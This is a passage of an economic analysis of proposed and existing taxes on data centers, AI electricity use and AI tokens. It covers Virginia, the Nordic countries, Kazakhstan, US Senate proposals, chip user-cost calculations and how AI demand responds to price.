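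The regional power market had already raised data centers' electricity costs by about as much as the tax. American Action Forum reports that the price of capacity in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, rose by 833 percent for 2025–2026. Capacity payments go to power plants for being available when demand peaks. In most of PJM, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, which adds 1 cent per kWh for a data center running around the clock. The comparison is rough, because Virginia's main zone cleared at a higher price and Dominion owns many of its own plants. Still, investment continued. TaxProf Blog puts it at $80 billion in the region over two years, which suggests that a cent per kWh isn't enough to drive the industry away.

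Measuring the tax's own effect would require comparing taxed data centers with similar ones that did not face it. AEP Ohio introduced its own minimum charges for large data centers in 2025, which complicates a comparison with Ohio. Within Virginia, the tax exempts facilities below 1 megawatt and those that mainly provide communications, but neither kind is much like a hyperscale campus. The best approach is probably to study many states, accounting for each one's electricity charges, once a few years of data are available.

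### Larger increases in the Nordic countries

Several European countries have taxed electricity for decades and gave data centers a discount on the tax to attract them. Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and studies data centers, notes that Sweden and Norway have ended their discounts and that Finland scheduled data centers to move to its general rate in July 2026. France, by contrast, introduced a discount in 2019. The table gives approximate rates in US cents, converted at the exchange rates around the time of each change.

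| Place | What changed | Old rate per kWh | New rate per kWh | Change in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | New tax, July 2026 | None | 1.1 cents | +1.1 |
| Sweden | Discount ended, July 2023 | 0.6 öre | 39 öre | +3.6 |
| Norway | Discount ended, January 2023 | 0.5 øre | 16 øre for most of the year | +1.5 |
| Finland | Discount ended, July 2026 | 0.05 euro cents | 2.2 euro cents | +2.5 |
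| France | Discount introduced, 2019 | 2.25 euro cents | 1.2 euro cents | −1.2 |
| Kazakhstan | New tax on crypto miners, January 2022 | None | 1 tenge | +0.2 |

Sweden's increase was more than three times the size of Virginia's tax. Headlines at the time correctly called it a 6,000 percent rise, but that figure is not very informative because the old rate was close to zero. At November 2026 rents, an extra 3.6 cents per kWh would raise the cost of an H100 by 1.7 percent. The same increase would raise the power price of a crypto miner paying 5 cents per kWh by about 70 percent.

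Large AI and cloud companies still planned to invest in Sweden after the tax change. In June 2024, a year after the change, Microsoft announced that it would spend 33.7 billion kronor (about $3.2 billion) on cloud and AI facilities there over two years. A year later, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced plans for up to 95 billion kronor. Companies don't always build what they announce, and these announcements leave out projects that went elsewhere, so they rule out a collapse in investment but not a modest decline.

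Finland is the closest available comparison for Sweden. It kept its tax discount for three years after Sweden ended its own. The two countries have similar climates and plenty of low-carbon power, and they compete for data centers. A researcher could check whether data-center load grew more slowly in Sweden than in Finland after July 2023. However, Finland's Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor began regular production in April 2023 and helped push down Finnish power prices, so faster growth in Finland could reflect cheaper power, the tax discount or both.

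Finland's own change allows the reverse comparison, since Sweden's tax treatment of data centers did not change this time. If load growth in Finland slows relative to Sweden after July 2026, having sped up after July 2023, the tax becomes a much more convincing explanation. It will take a few years to find out. Because Finland's government decided on the change in 2025, some developers may have adjusted their plans before the higher rate took effect.

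In Norway the main target was crypto mining. The government said it ended the discount because of pressure on the power supply and the growth of mining. The tax of 1.5 cents per kWh is a substantial cost for a miner, but it evidently didn't drive miners out, since in June 2025 the government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that use power-intensive methods to mine cryptocurrency. A month later, OpenAI and its partners announced a large AI data center near Narvik, in the north. Norway doesn't offer a clean comparison either, because power prices in the south had been far above those in the north since 2021, which gave companies a reason to move within the country regardless of the tax.

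The French case is even less useful for measuring how data centers respond to electricity taxes. The discount was worth about 1 euro cent per kWh and applied only to consumption above 1 million kWh a year. In February 2022, during the energy crisis, France cut the tax for nearly all businesses to 0.05 euro cents per kWh, which for two years wiped out most of the tax advantage data centers had over other companies. Data centers did expand in France during this period, but they also expanded nearly everywhere else, and France's large nuclear fleet was another attraction.

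### Crypto miners and Kazakhstan's tax

An electricity tax should have its clearest effect on crypto mining, and the IMF model described earlier predicts a large effect. Miners run specialized computers that compete to add entries to a currency's shared ledger. They don't need to be near customers, and they can move their machines in shipping containers.

Bitcoin miners can relocate quickly, but part of the apparent relocation after China banned mining in the spring and summer of 2021 seems to have been concealment. China's share of the computing power behind Bitcoin, as measured by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, fell from nearly half to about zero within months, then returned to around a fifth by the autumn. Many miners had apparently hidden their locations and carried on. A tax could also lead miners to hide, since those who hide from the authorities don't pay it.

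Many of the miners who did leave China moved to neighboring Kazakhstan, where coal power was cheap. By August 2021 the country had about 18 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining, and its grid was under strain. The government introduced a tax of 1 tenge per kWh, about 0.2 US cents, from January 2022. Kazakhstan's share was about 13 percent that month, but the tax had only just taken effect, so the decline is weak evidence that it drove miners away.

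Most of the decline, however, came before the tax began. The tax of 0.2 cents was a minor problem for miners compared with losing power altogether. The grid operator had been rationing their power since the autumn, and in November 2021 the mining company Xive closed a site in the south because it could not get enough electricity. In January the government shut down the internet during mass unrest, and late that month the grid operator cut miners off entirely.

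Kazakhstan had about the same amount of Bitcoin mining in January 2022 as in August 2021, although its share of the network's computing power fell from 18 to 13 percent. The whole network's computing power grew by roughly half over that period. Kazakhstan's share fell mainly because other countries, above all the United States, were adding machines faster.

Kazakhstan later replaced the flat tax with a sliding scale. From 2023, miners buying the cheapest power owed several times the original rate, while those using renewable power still paid 1 tenge. This was a sensible way to discourage miners from using cheap electricity that households needed, and the increase was large enough that miners' response should have been visible. But the government also began licensing miners and restricted when and where they could buy grid power, so a miner who left in 2023 might have left because of any of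 these rules.

The effect of Sweden's higher rate on miners is similarly hard to isolate. The rate took effect while the tax agency was pursuing mining companies over value-added tax they had reclaimed, with demands that eventually totaled nearly 1 billion kronor. Bitcoin's price also more than doubled during 2023, which made mining more profitable while the tax made it less profitable. Researchers could separate these influences by using utilities' records of each site's monthly electricity use to compare miners with other data centers on the same grid.

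## Would a levy slow the building of data centers?

The main federal proposals would raise the revenue a new AI chip has to earn by roughly 3 to 6 percent. That would stop some barely profitable projects, but the effect would be small compared with the growth of the industry, whose US construction has quadrupled in four years. A levy would have even less effect while shortages of chips or power connections, rather than a lack of customers, limit construction. How much construction would move to other countries is harder to estimate.

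### What a chip has to earn

A company buys a chip if it expects the chip to earn at least what it costs to own. Economists call this yearly cost the user cost of capital. It consists mainly of the return that investors could have earned elsewhere and the value that the equipment loses as it ages. Corporate tax then raises or lowers the total:

user cost = price × (required return + depreciation) × (1 − tax rate × z) ÷ (1 − tax rate)

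Depreciation is the share of its value that the equipment loses in a year. The variable z is today's value of the tax deductions a company gets for each dollar it spends. It equals 1 if the company can deduct the whole cost at once, and is lower if the deductions are spread over several years, because a later deduction is worth less than one today.

Suppose a B200 costs $40,000 and loses 25 percent of its value a year, and investors require a return of 8 percent after tax. Bonus depreciation, which a 2025 law made permanent, lets companies deduct the full price of equipment immediately. That sets z at 1, and the tax terms cancel out because the government in effect pays 21 percent of the chip's price through the deduction and then takes 21 percent of what the chip earns. The user cost in the first year is $40,000 × (0.25 + 0.08), or $13,200, which is $1.51 per hour of continuous use.

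The company could instead spend the same $40,000 on a building that loses 3 percent of its value a year. Tax law spreads deductions for a building over 39 years, which makes z about 0.33 and raises the user cost by 18 percent, to about $5,200 a year. Most of that is the return investors require, whereas most of a chip's user cost is lost value. A one-percentage-point rise in the required return therefore adds about 10 percent to the user cost of the building but only 3 percent to that of the chip.

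Chips may lose more than the assumed 25 percent of their value each year. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, reports that AI data centers often replace their equipment after three years, compared with five or six for ordinary cloud computing. If a chip lost 40 percent of its value a year, its user cost would be $19,200.

### Taxing the purchase or the operation

The B200 also uses about $1,750 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), so it has to earn at least $14,950 in its first year. That leaves out its share of the building, the network and the staff. Different taxes add to this figure in different ways:

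| Tax | Added to what a new B200 must earn in a year | Increase | Do chips already in use pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kWh of electricity | $175 | 1.2% | Yes |
| Loss of the immediate write-off | $430 | 2.9% | No |
| 3% of receipts | $460 | 3.1% | Yes |
| 6% of the purchase price | $790 | 5.3% | No |

A purchase tax raises the price in the formula, so the company has to recover the tax and earn a return on it. The company deducts an electricity charge in the year it pays it, so each dollar of that tax requires only one more dollar of revenue.

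Losing the immediate write-off lowers z. Under the standard five-year schedule, a company deducts 20 percent of a chip's cost in the first year, 32 percent in the second, and the rest over four more tax years. At an 8 percent discount rate, those deductions are worth 88 cents per dollar of cost, so z is 0.88. The company still deducts the full cost, but the delay is about as expensive as a 3.3 percent purchase tax.

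These differences matter most for equipment that a company already owns. The $40,000 is spent, so the owner keeps the chip running as long as the rent covers the cost of operating it. An H100 uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour, and its rent fell to a low of $1.45 an hour in late 2025. Even at that rent, an electricity tax would have to exceed 90 cents per kWh before the owner switched the chip off, if electricity were the only operating cost. The owner could sell the chip, but the buyer would face the same comparison and would probably run it too.

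An operating charge collects money from existing data centers without shutting them down, and it slows construction only because developers expect to pay it. A purchase tax takes nothing from existing centers and can even help their owners, since fewer new chips means less competition. It also gives companies a reason to buy before the tax begins and to keep old machines longer afterwards. Walczak describes a similar response where local governments tax the value of business equipment. Some companies replace servers less often, or wait until after the assessment date to replace them.

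TaxProf Blog suggests that other states could copy Virginia's combination of tax breaks for buying equipment and surtaxes on operating it. That makes sense for a state that wants both the data centers and some money to cover the costs they impose, but it is a poor way to slow construction.

How much less companies would build depends on how their customers respond to higher prices. If demand for computing power falls 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, a tax that adds 3 percent to the revenue a chip must earn would eventually leave the country with about 3 percent fewer chips than it would have without the tax. That is about one month's growth if construction quadruples in four years.

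### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in July 2026. It would end bonus depreciation for "any property used in an AI data center", meaning one with at least one graphics processor and at least 20 percent of its use devoted to AI. Chips and other property already in service when the bill becomes law would keep the write-off.

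The bill would raise the user cost of some long-lived equipment more than that of chips. Companies can immediately write off property with a tax life of 20 years or less. That excludes the shell of a building, but accountants can assign many of the building's parts to shorter schedules. Compute Law Blog's *Cost segregation studies for AI data centers* estimates that these parts make up 40 to 60 percent of a building's cost, but it cites a firm that sells such studies, so the figure may be too high. For a part on the 15-year schedule, losing the write-off raises the user cost by about 10 percent, three times the increase for a chip, because the company waits much longer for its deductions.

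Data centers with a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings, would keep the write-off. This exemption could be large. Walczak's model of a $1 billion data center includes about $580 million of servers, and writing those off immediately is worth roughly $15 million more than using the five-year schedule. A developer who can get certified for less than that would save money by doing so. The bill might then improve buildings' efficiency more than it slows construction.

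The most detailed estimate of the bill's effects is the Tax Foundation's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson. They used the foundation's model of the whole economy and removed bonus depreciation from a share of all US investment in information and communication technology. In their central scenario, they assume that half of data centers pass the 20 percent AI threshold and that a tenth of those have the LEED certificate. The investment that loses bonus depreciation starts at $65 billion in 2027, grows 20.5 percent a year through 2030, and then gradually returns to its 2027 share of technology investment.

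| Scenario | Share above the AI threshold | Share of those with LEED certificate | Investment affected in 2027 | Revenue, 2027–2036 | Revenue after economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 25% | $37.9 billion | $17.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Central | 50% | 10% | $65.0 billion | $29.9 billion | $18.2 billion |
| High | 70% | 0% | $101.1 billion | $46.6 billion | $27.9 billion |

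The last column is lower because a slightly smaller economy generates less income and payroll tax. In every scenario, the bill reduces long-run output by less than 0.05 percent, or about $15 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Data-center construction could fall by a larger percentage, because AI data centers are such a small part of the economy that even a noticeable drop in construction would barely change total output.

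The estimates may also be based on too little investment. Dividing the affected investment by the share of data centers that the bill covers gives the same base in all three scenarios, about $144 billion in 2027. Yet Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few hyperscalers alone will make $581 billion in capital investments in 2026. Some of that pays for land, the shells of buildings and sites abroad, which would not count toward the base. But if the true base were twice as large, the revenue and the loss of output would roughly double.

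Most of the revenue arrives early. The central estimate is $6.9 billion in 2027 and slightly negative from 2034. On a $100 chip, the government collects $16.80 more in the first year, then gives it back as the company takes its remaining deductions. Lautz and colleagues conclude that the bill would discourage investment without raising much money in the long run. Their conclusion is broadly right, but the negative figures depend partly on assuming that the boom fades after 2030. If investment kept growing, the deductions delayed each year would exceed those coming due from earlier years, and revenue would stay positive.

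### Senator Wyden's tax on receipts

Senator Ron Wyden would end the same write-off for new data centers and add a tax on their sales. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper from August 2026, describes a tax on gross receipts "at a low single-digit rate". At a 3 percent rate, the two changes together would raise what a new B200 must earn by about 6 percent. The white paper would also deny data centers the tax breaks for investing in low-income areas and for real estate investment trusts. Draft legislation that Wyden released in October would also deny them research and development credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

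Taxing receipts is difficult when a company uses its own data center. When Google trains a model on its own chips, for example, nobody pays it rent. The committee staff would calculate a minimum level of receipts for the biggest operators by adding up their yearly expenses, a portion of the cost of their assets and a profit markup. Each operator would pay tax on the larger of this figure and its actual receipts. The white paper suggests applying the rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets, and to any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them.

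The minimum makes the tax partly a charge on owning chips. Suppose the formula counted a fifth of a chip's cost each year and added a 20 percent markup. A $40,000 chip would then have minimum receipts of $9,600 before counting electricity, and a 3 percent tax would be $288 even if the chip sat idle all year. A big operator would pay tax on chips it held in reserve, which an electricity tax would not cover.

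For all but the largest companies, the tax on a data center would fall by the share of its equipment, measured at original cost, that entered service before 2024. A center with $1 million of such equipment and $4 million of newer equipment would pay 20 percent less. This lowers the tax on investments made before the boom, but it also rewards operators who put off replacing old servers.

Opponents say Wyden is describing ordinary tax rules as special favors. Roundtable Weekly, the newsletter of a real-estate industry lobby, points out that the write-off applies to many kinds of investment, so denying it only to data centers would single them out. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports the plan and would add a federal tax on data centers' energy use. It suggests adjusting that tax for operators that help cut residential electricity rates.

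### Would tax rates really exceed 100 percent?

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the tax could take all of some data centers' profits and end new construction. The calculation starts from Walczak's model data center, which cost $1 billion and earns $33 million before tax on revenue of $220 million, a margin of 15 percent. Its total taxes range from 24 percent of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. A 3 percent tax on revenue would add $6.6 million, or 20 percent of profit, bringing the Santa Clara total to almost exactly 100 percent.

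Michel gets above 100 percent by lowering the margin to 10 percent. Profit is then $22 million, and the receipts tax takes 30 percent of it. Michel counts four of the 12 locations above 100 percent and eight above 90. Reducing the model's outside income taxes in proportion to profit gives nearly the same result, with Santa Clara at 143 percent, Elk Grove in Illinois at 131, Hillsboro in Oregon at 102 and Irving in Texas just under 100.

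The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions raise the rates. Michel adds the full $6.6 million to the tax bill, although companies can normally deduct such taxes from their taxable income. Walczak's model also applies the same $4.2 million of federal and out-of-state income tax everywhere, even though a company that pays more local tax has less income left to tax. With both deductions, and counting only federal income tax, the rate in Santa Clara at a 15 percent margin is about 90 percent.

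Michel also assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. Every large US competitor would owe the same tax, so some increase is likely. If the model firm passed 80 percent of the tax on to its customers, it would bear about $1.3 million, or 4 percent of its profit.

The biggest problem is that the model firm earns too little for anyone to build its data center, even without Wyden's tax. It makes $33 million a year before tax on a $1 billion investment, a return of 3.3 percent. In Santa Clara, existing taxes reduce that to $6.7 million, or 0.7 percent. The data center also doesn't look much like one built for AI. It draws 32 megawatts, enough to run about 16,000 B200s. Those chips would cost only slightly more than the servers in the model, but they would bring in more than $500 million a year if customers rented them around the clock at April's rate of $3.68 per chip per hour.

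Michel is right that a receipts tax takes the largest share of profit from operators with thin margins. That share is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A 3 percent tax takes 7.5 percent of profit from an operator with a 40 percent margin and 30 percent from one with a 10 percent margin. If rents fell close to cost, many AI data centers would have thin margins, and a tax that seemed harmless during the boom could stop a good deal of construction.

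### When chips or power are scarce

A tax slows construction less when companies already want to build more than they can. In April 2026, a B200 chip rented for about twice the $1.71 an hour that would cover its user cost and electricity. The building, network and staff account for some of the gap, but much of it was probably profit. If the factories that make AI chips are already producing all they can, a tax of 5 cents an hour reduces the profit on each chip without changing the number of chips.

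The committee staff reason similarly when they call the existing tax breaks unnecessary, given the "overwhelming demand" for data centers. The strength of that argument depends on what is scarce. If connections to the American grid are scarce, a developer can't take one to another country. A tax makes the connected site less valuable, so its owner loses money, but someone still builds there.

A worldwide shortage of chips is different, because chips can be sold to buyers in other countries. Losing the immediate write-off makes a $40,000 chip worth about $1,300 less to an American buyer. A foreign buyer who had been willing to pay $1,000 less than the American would now outbid them. The world would have as many chips as before, but fewer would be in the United States. Nvidia could prevent some of this by lowering its price to American customers, but the tax would then come out of Nvidia's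 profit.

A tax will also have more effect when shortages end. If the unsold computing power that The Information reported in late November persists, demand will become the limit on construction. Congress could also ease the shortages. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) reports that lawmakers are considering new costs for data centers alongside faster construction of the energy infrastructure they need. A developer might gladly pay an extra 3 percent to get power a year sooner, so a law that did both could increase construction even though it raised taxes.

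### Would data centers move abroad?

Critics of a levy often predict that it would send data centers to other countries. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternatives but gives no estimate of how many data centers a tax would move. Lautz and colleagues raise the same concern because neither Warner's bill nor Wyden's plan would tax data centers outside the United States.

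A 3 percent tax could affect where companies build data centers more than it affects their customers. Electricity makes up about 5 percent of an H100's rent, so an operator would save only 2 to 3 percent in a country where power was half the American price. Companies still seek out cheap power, and they might respond similarly to a tax of about that size.

Within the United States, taxes already influence where companies build. Walczak's model firm would pay $18 million a year more in Santa Clara than in Charlotte, nearly three times what a 3 percent receipts tax would cost it. Walczak attributes part of the growth in places such as Nebraska and Wyoming to their taxes, though Silicon Valley and Northern Virginia still attract data centers despite high tax bills. But moving from California to Nevada is much easier than moving to Brazil. A company that goes abroad may face US export rules on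 advanced chips, customers who want their data kept at home and the risk that a foreign government will interfere.

Warner's bill gives companies less reason to move abroad than a receipts tax would. US law already denies bonus depreciation to equipment used mainly abroad, so a company that moved its chips to Mexico would not regain the write-off on its US taxes. To save tax by moving, it would need better treatment under Mexico's own tax system. A tax on US receipts is easier to escape by moving, and the committee staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. The staff did specify that data centers in orbit would pay the tax on services to US customers.

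Finland offers a recent example of a company investing despite a higher tax. In September, two months after the country's electricity tax on data centers was due to rise, Google announced a $15 billion investment in AI and energy infrastructure there, including three data centers, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026). Finland's other attractions evidently outweighed the tax, although Google might have planned something larger without it.

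On November 20, 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He acknowledged that he had not yet discussed the idea with officials, and he gave no rate, starting date or explanation of how the tax would work. Companies therefore can't calculate what it would cost them, but the threat may already make some hesitate before signing contracts abroad.

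If Congress enacted such a tax together with a domestic levy, American companies would have less to gain by building abroad, and the levy would reduce their total construction more. But Trump did not say whether the tax would apply to data centers that American companies only lease. If it didn't, an American AI company could avoid it by renting the building and chips from a foreign developer. Some companies also have reasons other than tax to build abroad. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued that American companies need backup sites outside the United States because keeping all their infrastructure in one country leaves them vulnerable.

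## Would businesses use less AI if it cost more?

Few businesses would use less AI because of a tax on electricity. Tokens are often a small part of the cost of automating a task, and an electricity tax would raise their price by only a fraction of a percent. A tax on tokens themselves could matter to companies that run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, but those companies also have the strongest reasons to look for ways to avoid it. As long as AI prices fall as fast as they did in 2026, a moderate tax would delay most automation by weeks rather than stop it.

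### When a task is worth automating

A business has a reason to automate a task when the full cost of using AI is lower than the cost of paying someone to do it:

tokens × price per token + checking + extra errors + set-up cost ÷ number of tasks < cost of a person doing the task

As an invented example, suppose a retailer answers 50,000 complaint emails a year. An employee who costs $36 an hour spends ten minutes on each, or $6 per email. A model could draft the replies instead, using 20,000 tokens per email at $10 per million tokens.

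| Cost per email with AI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.20 |
| Checking, two minutes of an employee's time | $1.20 |
| Extra errors, 2% of replies at $30 each | $0.60 |
| Set-up and upkeep, $100,000 a year | $2.00 |
| Total | $4.00 |

Tokens make up 5 percent of the total cost. A 10 percent tax on them adds 2 cents, which is what the retailer pays for two seconds of the employee's time. The price of tokens would have to rise elevenfold before the retailer would save money by giving the emails back to its staff.

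The set-up cost matters much more. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that has to adapt a model to its own data before a chatbot can serve any customers. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may not recover that cost, even if each conversation costs less with AI than with a person. The retailer breaks even at 25,000 emails a year. A 10 percent token tax raises that to about 25,126, so the tax would change the decision only for a retailer whose volume fell between those two figures.

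Tokens are a much larger part of the cost of running an agent. Suppose a programmer who costs $75 an hour needs eight hours for a job, for a total of $600. An agent doing the same job may reread the program's code hundreds of times and use 200 million tokens, which cost $200 at an average of $1 per million. With $75 for an hour of checking, $50 for errors and $25 for set-up, the total is $350, of which tokens are 57 percent. A 10 percent tax on the tokens adds $20, or almost 6 percent, to the total. The agent is still far cheaper than the programmer, but on jobs where the two cost nearly the same, a 6 percent increase could lead a business to choose the programmer.

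### Which businesses have large token bills

Most American businesses spend too little on AI for a tax on it to affect them much. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked senior executives in March 2026 what their firms would spend on AI that year, including software, hardware, training and IT support. The average was $2,068 per employee, 50 percent more than in 2025. But more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Even a firm that spent the full $200 on tokens would pay only $20 more per employee a year under a 10 percent tax.

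Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, finds an even wider gap in its customers' payments. According to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month, close to what the executives reported, while the top 1 percent spend $7,500. A 10 percent tax would cost those top firms up to $750 per employee per month.

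How much AI use falls after a tax depends mostly on a small number of companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the top 1 percent of spenders account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. As examples of high spending, Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions an employee who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month and an Nvidia executive whose research team's AI use cost more than its pay.

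Agents that need no supervision still seem to be a small part of business use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) points out that token use in Ramp's data falls sharply at weekends, as other corporate spending does. It would fall less if agents were working around the clock. This evidence is indirect, since an agent that answers customers only on workdays would also be idle on Saturday. But it suggests that most tasks still take an employee's time, which limits how much a token tax can change their total cost.

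Rising AI bills in 2026 changed which models people used more than whether they used AI. In the spring, technology executives were encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible. By July, companies were looking for cheaper AI because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. Uber capped each employee's tokens at $1,500 a month. Other companies made a cheaper model the default, and the share of use going to the most capable models fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September, Roytburg reports. Total token use kept rising.

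### How strongly demand responds to price

The most careful estimates of how AI use responds to price come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Any such study is difficult because better models cost more and also attract more users, so a simple comparison can make customers seem indifferent to high prices when they are paying for quality.

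Demirer and colleagues got around this by looking at open-source models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. Several companies host the same model and charge different prices for it, so quality stays roughly constant while price varies. The data consist of 32,539 daily observations, each giving one host's price and token sales for one model. The estimate depends on what the comparison holds constant:

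| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| Each model's demand on each day, and each host's usual appeal for that model | −1.11 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last figure, which means that a host that raises its price by 10 percent loses about 10 percent of its token sales. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.7 to −1.5. Part of the drop in sales occurs because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

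A tax would reduce AI use by less than the −1.11 estimate implies, at least at first. The estimate measures how readily customers switch between sellers. Customers can get the same model elsewhere when one host raises its price, but a tax would raise every host's price, so they would have to change models, use fewer tokens or pay more. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's response to be substantially weaker. The response could be stronger over several years, because companies take time to decide what to automate and to build the software for it.

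*State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, reports a much weaker response to price. Across models, a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But this comparison mixes cheap, simple models with expensive, capable ones, which is the problem Demirer and colleagues set out to avoid. It is therefore weak evidence of how use would change if the price of a given model rose.

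The price cuts of 2026 offer another test. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses' token use kept growing in August and September while their spending on tokens stayed flat. If only the price had changed, flat spending would imply an elasticity of −1, since use would have grown just enough to offset the lower price. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price fell 39 percent and token use rose 79 percent, which would imply an elasticity of about −1.2 on the same assumption.

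Both calculations probably overstate the effect of price. Models also improved during those months, and businesses would have used more AI even at constant prices. Some of the fall in the average price also came from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. The EconoTimes article doesn't name its data source, and its figures differ widely from Ramp's. It reports that spending rose 40 percent in October, while *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a rise of 1.65 percent among Ramp's customers.

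An elasticity between −0.3 and −1 seems a reasonable guess for the whole market in the first year or so. A token tax that raised prices by 10 percent would then reduce token use by 3 to 9 percent. An electricity tax that raised the price of an AI service by 0.2 percent would reduce use by at most 0.2 percent, too little to detect in a market where use can grow by more than that in a day.

### Ways round a levy

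A business can cut its tax bill without automating any less work, most easily by moving to a cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Suppose a company pays a 10 percent tax on all its tokens. If it moves a tenth of its work to a model that is 90 percent cheaper, its total bill, including the tax, falls to about what it was before the tax.

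Switching would save companies money even without the tax, so those that haven't switched must have other reasons. They may worry about privacy or support, or need something the test scores don't measure. Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models in September. Open-source models handled about a quarter of tokens on OpenRouter at the end of 2025, but its customers are mostly developers at young companies. A tax of a few percent adds little to a 90 percent saving, so it would probably persuade only companies that were already close to switching.

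Observers disagree about how easily companies switch models. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that billions of dollars of spending can move between model companies after a new release. MIT FutureTech was surprised by how many users stayed with older models on OpenRouter, where switching takes almost no effort. Testing a replacement takes time, and an application built around one model may behave differently with another.

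Companies can also save on tokens while keeping the same model. Caching stores a long passage the model has already processed, such as a company's instructions, so the model doesn't process it again with every request. Sellers charge much less for cached tokens. Shorter answers also help, because the tokens a model writes typically cost three times as much as those it reads. A business that asks for a one-paragraph summary instead of a full page pays less and may still get everything it needs.

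A business that runs a model on its own machines would avoid most token taxes, because there is no sale to tax and no seller to report the tokens. This is practical mainly for companies with steady, heavy use, since they have to buy or rent chips and employ people to run them. An electricity tax would still apply if the machines were in a large data center.

Businesses could also buy AI from foreign sellers. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarizes David Friedman's argument that a tax on American providers would work as a subsidy for AI run abroad, because American customers could send their requests there. That is true if the tax depends on where the model runs, but a tax based on where the customer is would apply to foreign and domestic sellers alike. The government would then have to get foreign companies to register and pay.

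Because of these options, a token tax would reduce taxed tokens by more than it reduced the work that businesses automate. If taxed tokens fell by 9 percent, a government could not conclude that businesses had given 9 percent of their automated work back to people.

### A percentage tax and its audits

Irwin and colleagues offer the most detailed design for a token tax. They would charge a percentage of what the model company bills, and only AI companies above a certain revenue would pay. The AI Daily Brief mentions two other percentage proposals. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 percent surcharge, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue.

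Irwin and colleagues worry that model companies would underreport their tokens. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways, so a company could report the split with the smallest count. Many models also generate hidden reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. The cloud company that runs the model would therefore act as an independent auditor, in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
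2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on how many tokens a model of that type normally uses.
3. If the standard amount can't settle the matter, the model company has to show an auditor how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last stage would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the other two. Companies would also resist that stage most, since it exposes their trade secrets. When one company owns both the model and the data center, as Google does, Irwin and colleagues would put the same requirements on the combined company, which would leave the scheme without an independent auditor.

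Auditing token counts may be less necessary than it seems. If the tax is 10 percent of the bill, tax offices can check a company's sales, which they already know how to do. The number of tokens matters if the tax is a fixed sum per token, or if a company sells AI as part of a larger package and the tax office has to work out how much of the price to count. A standard charge per request would avoid counting tokens, but it would also remove the reward for shorter answers, because a company would owe the same amount however few tokens its model used.

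Self-hosting is a harder problem. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with monitoring devices built into the hardware. That would be a large system to build for a tax, and it would have to cover every business that owns powerful chips, not just the few companies that sell models. The problem matters little for businesses' own use of AI under their design, because it exempts sales between businesses.

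### Cuban's charge per token

Mark Cuban's proposal would have a much larger effect on some prices. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens, the most he suggested, would add 5 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens and 50 percent to the price of one that costs $1. The charge would apply to commercial AI providers. Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, Digital Today reported.

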